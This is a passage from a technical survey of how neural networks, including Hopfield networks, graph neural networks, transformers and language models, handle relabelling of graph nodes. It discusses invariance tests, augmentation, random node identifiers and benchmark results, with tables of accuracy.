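The extra flexibility may be part of the reason. With 66 units, enough for a 12-node graph, a general energy of degree 2 has 2,211 coefficients, and invariance reduces them to 3. A general energy of degree 6 has about 100 million coefficients, and even an invariant one has 113. The networks in the experiment cannot vary all these coefficients independently, but they may still have many more ways to store the training cliques without storing the other cliques.

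### Test error that rises before it falls

Adding training graphs can increase a Hopfield network's error. Murray and colleagues trained networks on cliques of 8 and 12 nodes in 32-node graphs, with five independent training sets for each sample size. They started the networks from 10,000 random cliques and measured the share of entries that had changed by the time the networks stopped. As the sample grew, this error fell, rose, and then fell to zero. The rise was more pronounced for the smaller cliques.

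The share of graphs stored exactly also rose and fell for the bipartite and Johnson graphs, and for a 32-node ring-like graph in which each node has edges to the nodes 2, 3 and 5 places away. This share can be zero even when the error per entry is low, since a network with 496 units that gets one entry wrong in every test graph has an error per entry of only 0.2%.

This pattern resembles double descent, in which test error temporarily rises as the model or the training set grows. In linear regression, the error usually peaks when there are about as many examples as parameters, where fitting noisy data exactly can require very large weights. That explanation does not directly apply here, because the cliques contain no noise and some network can always store the whole class. Murray and colleagues leave the cause open. Their results also suggest that cliques containing about half the nodes are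 the easiest to learn, and that small cliques need many more samples. Most of the clique experiments, including Hillar and Tran's original ones, used cliques of half the nodes, so they may make learning from a few relabellings look easier than it is for other clique sizes.

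## Experiments with feedforward networks and transformers given graphs

An invariant Hopfield network has only three distinct parameter values, so researchers can look for invariance directly in the weights. This is harder in deeper networks, where hidden units can come in any order and different parameters can define the same function. Most experimenters therefore test the outputs. Few of these experiments use graphs, and many of the graph experiments measure only accuracy.

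### Testing a trained network

One can test a network on a graph by running it on randomly relabelled copies and recording the output and predicted class for each. The variance of the outputs estimates the orbit variance. The share of copies whose predicted class differs from the most common one shows whether the variation affects decisions. If the dataset numbers nodes by some convention, the result for the original numbering should be recorded separately, because the network may have learned to rely on that convention.

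Suppose 1,000 random relabellings of a graph all leave the predicted class unchanged. If the true failure rate, meaning the fraction of relabellings that change the class, is $q$, the probability of this result is $(1-q)^{1000}$, which drops to 5% at $q\approx0.003$. The failure rate is therefore below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 relabellings without a failure. For a 20-node graph with no symmetries, 0.3% of the labelled copies is about $7\times10^{15}$.

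The limit applies only to relabellings drawn at random. A network might recognize 10-cliques on 20 nodes but fail when the clique occupies nodes 1 to 10. A test with a thousand random relabellings would miss this failure 99.5% of the time, yet anyone who can choose the numbering can cause it every time. A tester can look for such failures by trying all 190 swaps of two labels, keeping the swap that changes the output most, and repeating. Finding no failures this way does not prove that there are none.

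Relabelling one graph a thousand times tests the network on that graph only, while relabelling each of a thousand graphs once gives an average failure rate, which can hide a few graphs on which the network often fails. The tester should also repeat the test on graphs unlike the training data, since a network can be invariant on one family of graphs and not on another.

A network's accuracy also limits how often renumbering a graph can change its predicted class. If the network misclassifies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of randomly numbered test graphs, two random numberings of the same graph get different classes at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time, because when the classes differ, at least one must be wrong. This limit is 2% for a network with 99% accuracy, but at 60% accuracy it is 80%, which is too loose to tell us much.

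### The PiNet isomorphism test

An early experiment tested whether networks recognize relabelled graphs. Meltzer, Gutierrez Mallea and Bentley (2019), in *PiNet*, generated five random graphs with 50 nodes and made 100 relabelled copies of each. All five had the same list of node degrees (numbers of edges per node), so a classifier could not separate them by counting edges. After training on a small number of copies, a network had to identify which of the five graphs each unseen copy came from.

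PiNet passes messages in two parallel stacks, which produce matrices $Z_A$ and $Z_X$ with one row per node, and then computes $Z_A^{\top}Z_X$. Relabelling the nodes with a permutation matrix $P$ gives $(PZ_A)^{\top}(PZ_X)=Z_A^{\top}Z_X$, so the product is invariant. The comparison included two versions of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common message-passing design. One added up the node outputs, which makes it invariant. The other fed the node outputs in order into a dense layer, so its answer could depend on how the nodes were numbered.

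PiNet was the most accurate, and its lead was statistically significant in all but one comparison. Invariance cannot fully explain this, because PiNet also beat two other invariant methods, the GCN with a sum and a classifier based on the Weisfeiler-Leman test. PiNet did not always reach 100% accuracy. An invariant network gives all copies of a graph the same answer, so when it errs, it misclassifies a whole class. Meltzer and colleagues explain that, with few training examples, PiNet sometimes failed to separate some of the five classes.

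They also compared the networks on five standard datasets of molecules and proteins. The table gives mean accuracy over ten train-test splits.

| Network | MUTAG | NCI1 | NCI109 | PROTEINS | PTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN with dense layer | 86% | 73% | 72% | 71% | 63% |
| GCN with sum | 86% | 72% | 73% | 74% | 61% |
| PiNet | 88% | 74% | 71% | 75% | 63% |

Here the order-sensitive network did about as well as the invariant ones. Most of the differences were smaller than the variation between splits, which was 2 to 7 percentage points. The dense layer may have learned to treat all positions alike, or the files may list atoms in a consistent order that caused no trouble. Randomly reordering the atoms in the test molecules would distinguish these explanations.

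### Feedforward networks and unordered inputs

Even the order-sensitive network in the PiNet test had equivariant message-passing layers below its dense layer. There is little direct evidence about feedforward networks that read a whole adjacency matrix, because controlled comparisons with invariant networks, with and without augmentation, are hard to find.

The nearest substitute uses sets of points, which, like the nodes of a graph, have an arbitrary order, but which have no edges. Lyle and colleagues classified scans of household objects into ten categories, with each scan stored as a list of points. They compared PointNet, an invariant network, with a version that had a fully connected layer in place of the symmetric pooling step, and with a third network that was invariant only to some permutations.

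| Network | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.2% | 65% |
| Partly invariant | 17.2% | 24.8% |
| PointNet | 24% | 24.5% |

The fully connected network fitted the training scans almost perfectly and failed on most new ones. Partial invariance brought the test error close to PointNet's. But a graph network must also represent which nodes share an edge, so these results may not hold for adjacency matrices.

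*When and How to Canonize* gives a theoretical reason for such a gap. It bounds the difference between training and test error using the number of small balls needed to cover all possible inputs. An invariant model needs to cover only one member of each orbit, which can reduce the number of balls by a factor as large as the size of the group.

Sorting the points first may help much less than using an invariant model. For 20 points in a three-dimensional unit cube and balls of radius 1/4 (measured by the largest difference in any coordinate), the paper's formulas give at most 888,030 balls to cover the inputs of an invariant model, but at least $2\times10^{12}$ if the program sorts by the first coordinate. A tiny change can swap the order of points with equal first coordinates, so sorting puts many similar point sets far apart. These numbers compare upper bounds on the error, and the actual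 errors may differ less.

### Transformers that read adjacency matrices

A transformer computes a score for every pair of items in its input and uses the scores to set how much information passes between them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, gave transformers one row of the adjacency matrix per node, with ones added on the diagonal. The task was to predict whether a path connects each pair of nodes. The correct output is equivariant, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that the network is equivariant, because it can give each column of the matrix its own weights.

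Their clearest evidence on symmetry comes from a simplified transformer with one layer, trained on random eight-node graphs. Its input is $h=[I,A]$, where the identity matrix $I$ gives each node its own identifier, and it computes the pairwise scores

$$hWh^{\top}=W_{11}+W_{12}A+AW_{21}+AW_{22}A.$$

The matrix $W$ has 256 entries in four $8\times8$ blocks. Ye and colleagues prove that, for non-negative weights, the layer is equivariant exactly when each block has a single value on its diagonal and a single value everywhere else, which leaves eight free numbers in $W$.

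$W$ started with random weights and approached this form during training, although nothing constrained it to. The same happened in deeper versions of the simplified transformer. In the training data, each possible edge was present independently with the same probability, so all labelled copies of a graph were equally likely and training resembled full augmentation. The theorems about augmented training of deep networks guarantee only that a network that starts in the fixed subspace stays there, but these networks started outside it and moved towards it. The match was approximate, and the graphs had only eight nodes.

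*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that four weight matrices in a transformer trained to search graphs remain permutation-invariant throughout training. Within each matrix, all diagonal entries are therefore equal, as are all off-diagonal entries. This symmetry reduces the analysis of training to eight numbers for any number of nodes.

An equivariant network can still learn the wrong rule. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random 20-node graphs, and it predicted every pair of nodes correctly on almost all new graphs of the same kind. It did so on almost none of the graphs made of two separate 10-node chains or two separate 10-cliques.

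Their analysis of the simplified transformer suggests that it uses a shortcut based on node degrees. The off-diagonal values in the equivariant form let the network score a pair of nodes by multiplying their degrees. This works fairly well on random graphs because well-connected nodes usually belong to the same component. In the two cliques, every node has the same degree, so connected and unconnected pairs get the same score. Because this rule is exactly equivariant, the failure on new graphs does not show that the transformer had lost its symmetry. Only a relabelling test could show such a loss.

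The choice of training graphs made a large difference. Ye and colleagues prove that an $L$-layer simplified transformer can handle paths of up to $3^L$ edges, or 9 for two layers. Training on longer paths encourages the model to learn the shortcut. When they removed training graphs with shortest paths above this limit, the standard transformer also generalized to the two chains and did better on the two cliques.

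### Transformers with random node orders

Some transformers randomly renumber a graph's nodes each time they read it. *Plain Transformers are Surprisingly Powerful Link Predictors* (2026) describes one, called PENCIL, that predicts whether an edge should link two given nodes. It always numbers these two nodes 0 and 1 and the rest at random, so relabelling the original graph doesn't change the probability distribution of the output.

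A single prediction can still change from one run to the next. On a 20-node graph, the 18 remaining nodes can be numbered in about $6.4\times10^{15}$ ways. Averaging predictions over several numberings reduces the variation, but each extra numbering requires another run of the network. The guarantee about the distribution would hold even if every run gave a very different answer, so a tester should measure how much the output varies between runs.

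### Random identifiers on real graphs

The most direct recent measurements on real graphs come from message-passing networks with random node identifiers. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (2026) notes that such networks are equivariant only on average. *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual predictions vary.

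They gave every node 64 random numbers as its identifier and drew new ones throughout training. After each pass through the data, they took up to 1,000 examples and redrew the identifiers 10,000 times for each. Their invariance ratio is the share of draws that give the most common predicted class, averaged over the examples. It is 1 if the identifiers never affect the prediction, and it cannot fall below 0.5 when there are two classes.

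Redrawing identifiers changes which node has which numbers, as relabelling does if the numbers stay in their original positions, and it also changes the numbers themselves. For relabelling alone, the average ratio would be at least as high as the measured one.

The table shows results for TransformerConv, a message-passing network with transformer-style attention. Scores for the first two datasets are accuracies. Scores for the molecules are the probability, in percent, that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50.

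| Dataset | Ratio, training graphs | Ratio, test graphs | Score without identifiers | Score with identifiers | Score with identifiers and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects of papers | 0.73 | 0.70 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 76.1 |
| Squirrel (web pages) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 35.3 |
| Molecules, BACE1 binding | 0.70 | 0.68 | 74.9 | 65.3 | 75.0 |
| Molecules, blood-brain barrier | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60.9 | 55.4 | 59.2 |

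A ratio of 0.68 on a two-class task means that two random draws give different answers for between 32% and 44% of the molecules. At least one answer in each differing pair is wrong. The ratios are nearly as low on the training graphs as on the test graphs, so the networks did not become invariant even on data they had seen.

In most cases the ratio fell during training, even though the networks kept seeing new identifiers. A network that ignores the identifiers has a ratio of 1, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues suggest that the ratio drops as the network starts to use them. They found the same trend when they changed the number of identifiers and when they used strong weight decay.

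Their remedy, ICON, runs the network with two draws of identifiers and penalizes the squared difference between the outputs of the last message-passing layer. They penalize only that layer because, as they prove, a network whose layers are all unaffected by the identifiers can compute nothing more than a network without identifiers. For example, a three-layer network can detect triangles by passing identifiers along edges for two layers and then checking whether a node's own identifier has come back, so its earlier layers depend on the identifiers even though its final answer does not.

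ICON raised the invariance ratio on every dataset. It improved on the score of networks without identifiers in 23 of 30 combinations of network and dataset, and roughly matched their score in four others.

Random identifiers without a penalty can work on some tasks. In one test on 600 pairs of graphs that message passing alone cannot distinguish, networks trained with fresh identifiers reached almost 100% test accuracy, so their answers can hardly have depended on which identifiers were drawn. ICON reached the same accuracy sooner. Networks needed identifiers for this task, whereas on the molecule datasets they did better without them.

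*When and How to Canonize* found much smaller variation for a different symmetry, the choice of sign for each eigenvector. The probabilities predicted by a molecular property network trained with random signs typically varied by about 0.003 to 0.005 across 64 draws of the signs. A change this small affects the predicted class only when the probability is very close to the threshold. There are far fewer sign choices than node relabellings, however, so the result does not show that augmentation would work as well for node order.

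### Invariance on unfamiliar graphs

Lyle and colleagues' networks learned to treat rotated digits alike, but as training went on, their outputs varied more and more when pictures of clothing were rotated. Invariance learned from augmentation can therefore fail on new kinds of data. The experiment used only images and four rotations, so it doesn't show how often this happens with graphs.

For graphs, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that the same failure is possible. A function can ignore the identifiers on every graph in one set but depend on them on a graph outside it. They also tested networks on unfamiliar graphs, where the task was to decide whether each node belongs to a triangle, using 100 random graphs with 100 nodes each. Each new node attached to two existing nodes as the training graphs grew, and to three in the unfamiliar test graphs.

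| GraphConv network | Accuracy on familiar graphs | Accuracy on unfamiliar graphs |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | 75.4% | 53.7% |
| Random identifiers | 74.9% | 57.0% |
| Random identifiers and penalty | 88.5% | 78.2% |

Accuracy fell for all three networks. The first network is invariant by construction, so its drop of more than 20 points cannot come from a loss of invariance. Unfamiliar graphs are harder for it, perhaps because the share of nodes in triangles changes. The drop for the second network may have the same cause.

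The network with random identifiers had an invariance ratio of 0.95 on the training graphs, yet it did no better on familiar graphs than the network without them. It had probably learned to mostly ignore its identifiers. Adding the penalty raised the ratio to 1.00 and increased accuracy by more than 13 points, so the network trained with the penalty must have used its identifiers.

No published experiment seems to have repeated Lyle and colleagues' measurement with node relabellings. Such an experiment would train a network without built-in invariance on one family of graphs and track its orbit variance on another. The transformers of Ye and colleagues would be natural ones to test first. They predict connectivity almost perfectly on random graphs, so they must be nearly equivariant there. Their accuracy is low on the chains and cliques, so it is unclear whether they are nearly equivariant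 on those graphs too.

### Graph generators

Networks that generate graphs can make their output invariant with little computation. Many are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted examples and create a new graph by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. An invariant generator must be equally likely to produce any labelled copy of a graph, which can make learning harder.

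In *SwinGNN*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2023) attribute part of the difficulty to the number of targets. Suppose the only training graph is the four-node path 100101. A generator without built-in invariance needs to learn only this edge vector, so its best prediction for a very noisy input is 100101. An invariant generator has all 12 labelled copies as targets, so its best prediction under heavy noise is their average, which is 1/2 for every possible edge. A 20-node graph without symmetries gives an invariant generator about $2.4\times10^{18}$ targets. Yan and colleagues explain that the ideal denoising step depends on a mixture with one component per target, and that mixtures with more components are often harder to learn.

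Their generator, SwinGNN, has no built-in invariance, so the program makes sampling invariant by randomly relabelling the nodes of each generated graph. Every labelled copy of that graph is then equally likely, whichever copy the network produced. For example, if the network always outputs 100101, the program returns each of the 12 copies of the path with probability 1/12.

SwinGNN substantially outperformed earlier methods on most measures across synthetic graphs, proteins and molecules. Dropping built-in invariance also allowed a more flexible architecture, so part of the gain may come from that flexibility rather than from the smaller number of targets.

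Random relabelling makes the distribution of new graphs invariant but does not change the network. If a chemist gives the network part of a molecule to complete, the result may still depend on how the known atoms are numbered. Calculating the probability of a particular graph also requires adding up the probabilities of all its labelled copies.

Among later molecule generators, those in *Rethinking Diffusion Models with Symmetries through Canonicalization* and *GraViti* also train on atoms in a fixed order.

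### When node order carries information

Node order can also carry information about the answer. Suppose the graph of every active molecule in a dataset is a four-node path, and its file lists the atoms from one end to the other, giving 100101. The inactive molecules have the same graph, but a different program wrote their files and lists the atoms in an order that gives 110001. An order-sensitive network can classify all of the molecules correctly. An invariant network must give both groups the same answer, so it gets half of the molecules wrong if the groups are the same size. The order-sensitive network loses its advantage if someone renumbers the atoms.

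Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, propose a test for such conventions. They randomly transform half of the examples in a dataset and train a classifier to tell that half from the rest. If the original order is already random, the classifier can do no better than 50% accuracy on new examples.

If a dataset contains the path only in the form 100101, the best classifier classifies this edge vector as "original" and everything else as "relabelled". It is wrong only when a random relabelling happens to produce 100101, so its accuracy is $1-\tfrac{1}{24}$, or about 96%. If the dataset contains three of the 12 labelled copies equally often, the best possible accuracy drops to 87.5%.

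Lawrence and colleagues applied the test to crystals written as text, with the atoms listed one after another. A classifier recognized the original atom order with 95% accuracy. Gruver and colleagues had earlier trained a language model to generate crystals in this format and found that shuffling the atoms during training made the model worse, which Lawrence and colleagues attribute to the conventions in the atom order. However, *When and How to Canonize* cites studies of another text format, used for molecules, in which random orders often worked better than a canonical one.

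Averaging a trained model over all node relabellings never increases its expected squared error if the true function is invariant and all numberings are equally likely. Lawrence and colleagues show that averaging can do great harm when the numbering follows a convention, even if the true function is invariant.

A linear model with two inputs shows why. Suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, so swapping the inputs does not change the correct answer. The data follow a convention that puts the more variable quantity first, and $x_1$ has ten times the standard deviation of $x_2$. Because $x_2$ hardly varies, the data determine its weight poorly, but before averaging this does little harm because the weight multiplies a small number. Averaging gives both inputs the mean of the two weights, so the error in the second weight then affects the large input $x_1$.

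For independent Gaussian inputs and 103 training examples, the formulas of Lawrence and colleagues give the ordinary model an expected error, beyond the noise, of $0.02\,\sigma^2$. Averaging the model after training makes this error about 13 times as large, or about $0.26\,\sigma^2$. Full augmentation during training lowers it to about $0.01\,\sigma^2$, because the model then has only one weight to estimate.

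Augmentation can also hurt when a model has more parameters than examples. Lawrence and colleagues prove this for linear models in which order-sensitive features correlate strongly with invariant ones. An order-sensitive feature can then substitute well for an invariant one, but augmentation prevents the model from using it.

A dataset can follow a strong convention that has nothing to do with the task. Lawrence and colleagues therefore also measure how well a model can predict the answer from the convention alone, and compare this with its performance after random transformations. They ran this test on the orientations of molecules and three-dimensional shapes. For graphs, one could apply the same test to node order. Scoring the network on both the original and randomly renumbered test graphs would then show how much of its accuracy depends on the convention.

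## Tests of language models that read graphs as text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, numbers or pieces of them. To ask it about a graph, a user must describe the graph in text, and every graph has many equally good descriptions. The architecture does not force the model to treat these descriptions alike, so any such consistency has to come from training.

### One graph, many texts

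An edge list names the two ends of each edge. An adjacency list gives the neighbours of each node, often in sentences, and an adjacency matrix gives rows of zeros and ones. The table starts with an edge list for the four-node path, then changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Edges: (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) |
| Node names | Edges: (1, 2), (1, 3), (3, 4) |
| Order of edges | Edges: (3, 4), (1, 2), (2, 3) |
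| Order of endpoints | Edges: (2, 1), (2, 3), (4, 3) |
| Format | Node 1 is linked to 2. Node 2 is linked to 1 and 3. Node 3 is linked to 2 and 4. Node 4 is linked to 3. |

Only the second row relabels nodes, by swapping the numbers 1 and 2. The path has 12 labelled copies, and each can be written with 6 orders of the edges and 8 choices of endpoint order, so there are 576 edge lists in this format alone.

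When a test renames the nodes of a graph, it has to rename them in the question too. If nodes 1 and 2 swap names, "How long is the shortest path from 1 to 4?" becomes "How long is the shortest path from 2 to 4?", and the answer is still 3. If the question asks for the path itself, the answer changes from 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 1, 3, 4.

Node names and the order in which the text lists them are hard to separate completely. Exchanging 1 and 2 in the edge list (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) gives (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4), which is no longer sorted. Sorting it again changes the order as well as the names, so the tester has to choose between leaving the list unsorted and changing both.

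For some tasks, the correct answer depends on the nodes' names. A breadth-first search visits a starting node's neighbours before moving further out, and many benchmarks break ties by visiting lower-numbered nodes first. If the search starts at the centre of a star, swapping the numbers of two leaves also swaps their places in the correct visiting order, so a model that answers such questions correctly is not equivariant.

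### Changing only the node numbers

Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, separately varied the numbering of the nodes, the order of the edges and the text format. They used 49 tasks, ranging from counting nodes to computing maximum flows, with 100 graphs for each task.

They tested six models with public parameters. Two were Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Two more, called G1, were Qwen models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on graph problems. The last two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters and no special training on graphs.

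The test used ten random relabellings of each graph, with the edges sorted again after each one. On some tasks, accuracy fell when random node numbers replaced the dataset's own, and it fell more for G1 than for Qwen. One such task is to find a maximum matching in a bipartite graph, whose nodes form two groups with edges only between them. In the original data, the correct solution always splits the nodes into a block of low numbers and a block of high numbers. Fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on this pattern, which random relabelling destroys.

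Herbst and colleagues also measured how much the answers to numerical questions varied across the ten relabellings of a graph, relative to the range of answers for the task. By this measure, G1 was generally less sensitive than Qwen. The two results are compatible because G1 had learned to use the original numbering, but its answers varied less than Qwen's from one random numbering to another.

Most of that agreement came from higher accuracy. But on the hardest tasks, fine-tuning reduced the variation without raising accuracy much. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would also vary less, so the reduction is weak evidence that the models had learned to ignore the numbering.

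### Changing the order or the format

*Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024), an early study, found that the order in which the text describes a graph significantly affects accuracy on graph problems. *GraphSOS* (2025) gives an example in which GraphGPT, a language model trained on graph data, classified a paper in a citation network correctly under one order and incorrectly under another.

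Changing the order of the edges can make a task harder as well as changing the text. In a sorted edge list, most of a node's neighbours appear close together, but in a shuffled list the model has to search the whole list for them. Lower accuracy on shuffled lists may therefore come partly from the extra searching.

Herbst and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models were the most sensitive to such changes. The larger G1 model counted edges correctly for 97% of graphs when given the original edge lists. Its accuracy fell to 87.5% when they shuffled the lists, and to 13.2% when the shuffled lists also gave every edge in both directions, as (1, 2) and (2, 1). A model that counts entries instead of edges would make this mistake. Listing both directions raised accuracy at finding a node's neighbours in shuffled lists from 84.7% to 88.9%.

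An adjacency list, which likewise mentions every edge twice, also lowered the model's accuracy at counting edges, to 25%. This experiment does not isolate the effect of endpoint order, because listing both directions also makes the text longer.

Herbst and colleagues wrote each edge list in four formats: the original wording, JSON, and code for two graph libraries, NetworkX and PyG. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the four formats, averaged over tasks.

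| Model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 6.0 points | 5.9 points |
| G1 | 9.7 points | 10.5 points |
| gpt-oss | 5.4 points | 3.5 points |

G1 did best on average with the original wording, which it had seen in training. The largest gpt-oss model scored 88% in every format except PyG, which also accounted for most of G1's extra variation. PyG puts the two ends of each edge in separate lists and gives every edge in both directions, so its effect is not just due to code style.

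In *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs*, Vajda (2026) measured a much larger effect of order. Each node was a passage of text containing an access code, a reference to another node and a decoy reference. The model had to follow two or four references from a given starting node and report the code at the last one. Vajda fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on 16,000 of these graphs, then tested it on 200 graphs, each in 11 orders with the names unchanged.

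For two-step questions on 128-node graphs, accuracy was 94.0% when the relevant passages came first and in the order of the path. It was 37.3% when they came in reverse order, about three quarters of the way through the other nodes. With random orders, it was 74.2%. The model was still sensitive to order even though its training graphs had their nodes in random order. A test that used only random orders would have missed most of the effect.

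Vajda also built a version of the model that ignores node order by design. It restarts token positions at each node and represents the links between nodes with graph features such as the distances between them. Its prediction stayed the same in 11,997 of 12,000 comparisons, and rounding caused the three exceptions.

### Giving nodes new kinds of names

A random relabelling reuses the same numbers, but in practice nodes may have names such as "Server 8392" or "Knights Market", which can bring in associations or split into several tokens. *GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that describes each graph with four kinds of names, once as a plain graph problem and once as a story. Most of its test graphs have 10 to 40 nodes.

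The table gives accuracy on shortest-path questions. "Mixed" names include aliases, so the model must also identify which names refer to the same node.

| Model and wording | Consecutive numbers | Random numbers | Meaningful names | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.2, plain | 96.6% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2, story | 86.4% | 94.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, plain | 83.3% | 66.7% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
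| GPT-5-nano, story | 71.7% | 76.7% | 68.3% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, plain | 23.3% | 13.3% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, story | 56.7% | 68.3% | 65.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, plain | 60.0% | 40.0% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, story | 53.3% | 43.3% | 46.7% | 48.3% |

The percentages suggest about 60 questions per entry, so an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The first three models were least accurate with random numbers in plain problems but most accurate with them in stories. Qwen3-4B did worst with random numbers in both kinds of problem.

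### Equal accuracy and equal answers

Average accuracy can hide sensitivity to relabelling. Suppose a model answers a question about five graphs, each under two labellings:

| Graph | Labelling A | Labelling B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | wrong |
| 3 | right | right |
| 4 | right | right |
| 5 | right | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

If a model gets one of five graphs wrong, and a different one wrong after the nodes are relabelled, it scores 80% both times even though relabelling changed whether it was right on two graphs. With five labellings, it could score 80% on each and still get every graph wrong once. Even when the model gets the same graph wrong under two labellings, it may give different wrong answers.

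A test of invariance therefore has to report accuracy and also compare the answers graph by graph, after translating any node names back.

Published averages sometimes allow a rough estimate of how consistent a model's answers are. When Herbst and colleagues shuffled the edge lists ten times, the larger G1 model's accuracy at counting edges averaged 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points over 100 graphs. If the model failed on the same graphs every time, the standard deviation would be zero. If every graph had the same 12.5% chance of failure in each shuffle, the standard deviation would be about 3.3 points. If the shuffles are independent, a value of 2.0 implies that for any two shuffles, the model is right under one and wrong under the other on roughly 8% of graphs. Ten shuffles are too few for a precise figure, but the model's answers to some graphs clearly change between shuffles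 even though its average accuracy is stable.

### Asking whether two graphs are the same

One can also show a model a graph and a relabelled copy and ask whether they are isomorphic. Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige (2026), in *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure*, did this with 400 random graphs of 5 to 20 nodes, and also used 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs with 8 to 15 nodes. In a quarter of these pairs, the two graphs had the same node count, edge count and node degrees, so counting these could not tell them apart.

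The ranges in the table cover three formats and two prompts. The longer prompt defined isomorphism and explained that node names are arbitrary.

| Model | Correct on non-isomorphic pairs | Correct on relabelled copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.5–100% | 0–18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 0–0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.5–100% | 2–39.2% |

The high scores on non-isomorphic pairs are weak evidence that the models can tell graphs apart, because the models answered "non-isomorphic" for almost every pair. The longer prompt helped GPT-4o-mini and Llama somewhat but not Gemini. The format of the graphs also affected the results. With the longer prompt, Llama recognized 39.2% of the copies when the text gave the two ends of the edges in separate lists, but only 4.5% when it gave adjacency matrices.

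These models failed to recognize isomorphic graphs, but a model can fail at this and still be invariant to relabelling. Gemini gave the same answer for nearly every pair, so relabelling either graph would rarely have changed its answer. The study also did not include pairs of identical texts. If the models reject those too, the problem is a preference for one answer rather than the relabelling. The prompts did not ask for reasoning, and the longer one allowed only a one-label answer, so the models might do better if they could work through the problem before answering.

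Tests like these measure how a deployed system behaves, which is what its users need to know, but they cannot identify the cause. A model may split some numbers into awkward tokens, its training data may have followed a numbering convention, or it may favour one answer. Companies that run commercial models such as GPT-4o-mini do not publish their parameters or training data.

Even when a model's parameters are public, their distance to a fixed subspace is hard to interpret if the model reads graphs as text. Swapping the node names A and B in the input has the same effect as swapping the model's vectors for those two tokens. If relabelling leaves the hidden units in place, parameters in the fixed subspace must have equal vectors for A and B, so the model cannot distinguish the two nodes. A useful model therefore has to become invariant in some other way.

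### Models released in 2026

Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, tested newer models on much larger graphs. The nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations, written as ordinary reference lists among unrelated text. Each graph has several separate parts of 100 to 250 papers. In one task, the model decides whether a chain of citations links two given papers.

Accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. The GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions about chains of 16 or 32 papers, mostly because they answered "no". Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83% to 87% across the benchmark's three tasks for chains of up to 16 papers and 59% for chains of 32.

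In another experiment, each multiple-choice question listed four papers, exactly one of which was correct. Adding a fifth option, "none of these", which was never correct, lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna from 68% to 14%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. GPT-5.6 Luna also wrote about half as much reasoning with the fifth option, so it seems to have stopped searching early.

Tran and Saparov described each graph in only one way, so their results measure ability rather than invariance. The results suggest that consistent answers to hard questions could easily be misread, because a model that defaults to "no" gives the same answer under every labelling. Tests that vary the node names on a fixed graph seem to have covered only older or smaller models.

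### Whether training carries over

Fine-tuning raised the larger Qwen model's average accuracy on 47 of the 49 graph tasks from 34% to 69%. To see whether the gain extended to unfamiliar tasks, Herbst and colleagues wrote 12 new ones based on the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of matrices that describe the graph. The fine-tuned model had smaller errors than the original on 7 of the 12. The improvement was largest on the hardest tasks, but on half of the new tasks the fine-tuned model did no better than always guessing the average answer.

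Yuan and colleagues changed the names and the stories together, so their results do not measure the effect of names alone. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to answer directly, and it scored 37% on familiar kinds of stories and names but 27% on unfamiliar ones. A version that learned to call graph algorithms scored 89% on the familiar kinds and 73% on the unfamiliar ones. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts, raised these scores to 96% and 88%.

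The final model, trained with varied names, had an accuracy of 96.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across naming schemes. When the names were not varied during training, accuracy fell to 79.2% and the standard deviation rose to 5.8 points.

### Running a graph algorithm

A model that answers directly has to do the whole computation in text. Yuan and colleagues' model instead writes the graph in a standard format and chooses an algorithm for an ordinary program to run. If the model copies the graph correctly and chooses the right algorithm, the program finds the same shortest distance under every labelling. Most of the remaining sensitivity to labelling comes from the model's reading of the text.

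Small copying errors can change the answer, because a single missing edge may lie on the shortest path. Yuan and colleagues therefore rewarded the model both for reproducing the graph and for answering correctly. The model then copied 97.3% of the graphs without error. Without the reward for reproducing the graph, it copied only 63.1% perfectly, although it got about 95% of the individual edges right.

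Access to algorithms helps a language model only if the model uses them well. Access raised GPT-5-nano's average accuracy from 30% to 47%, but left a Llama model with 3 billion parameters below 5%. An instruction-tuned Qwen3 model's accuracy on breadth-first search fell from 70% to 60%.

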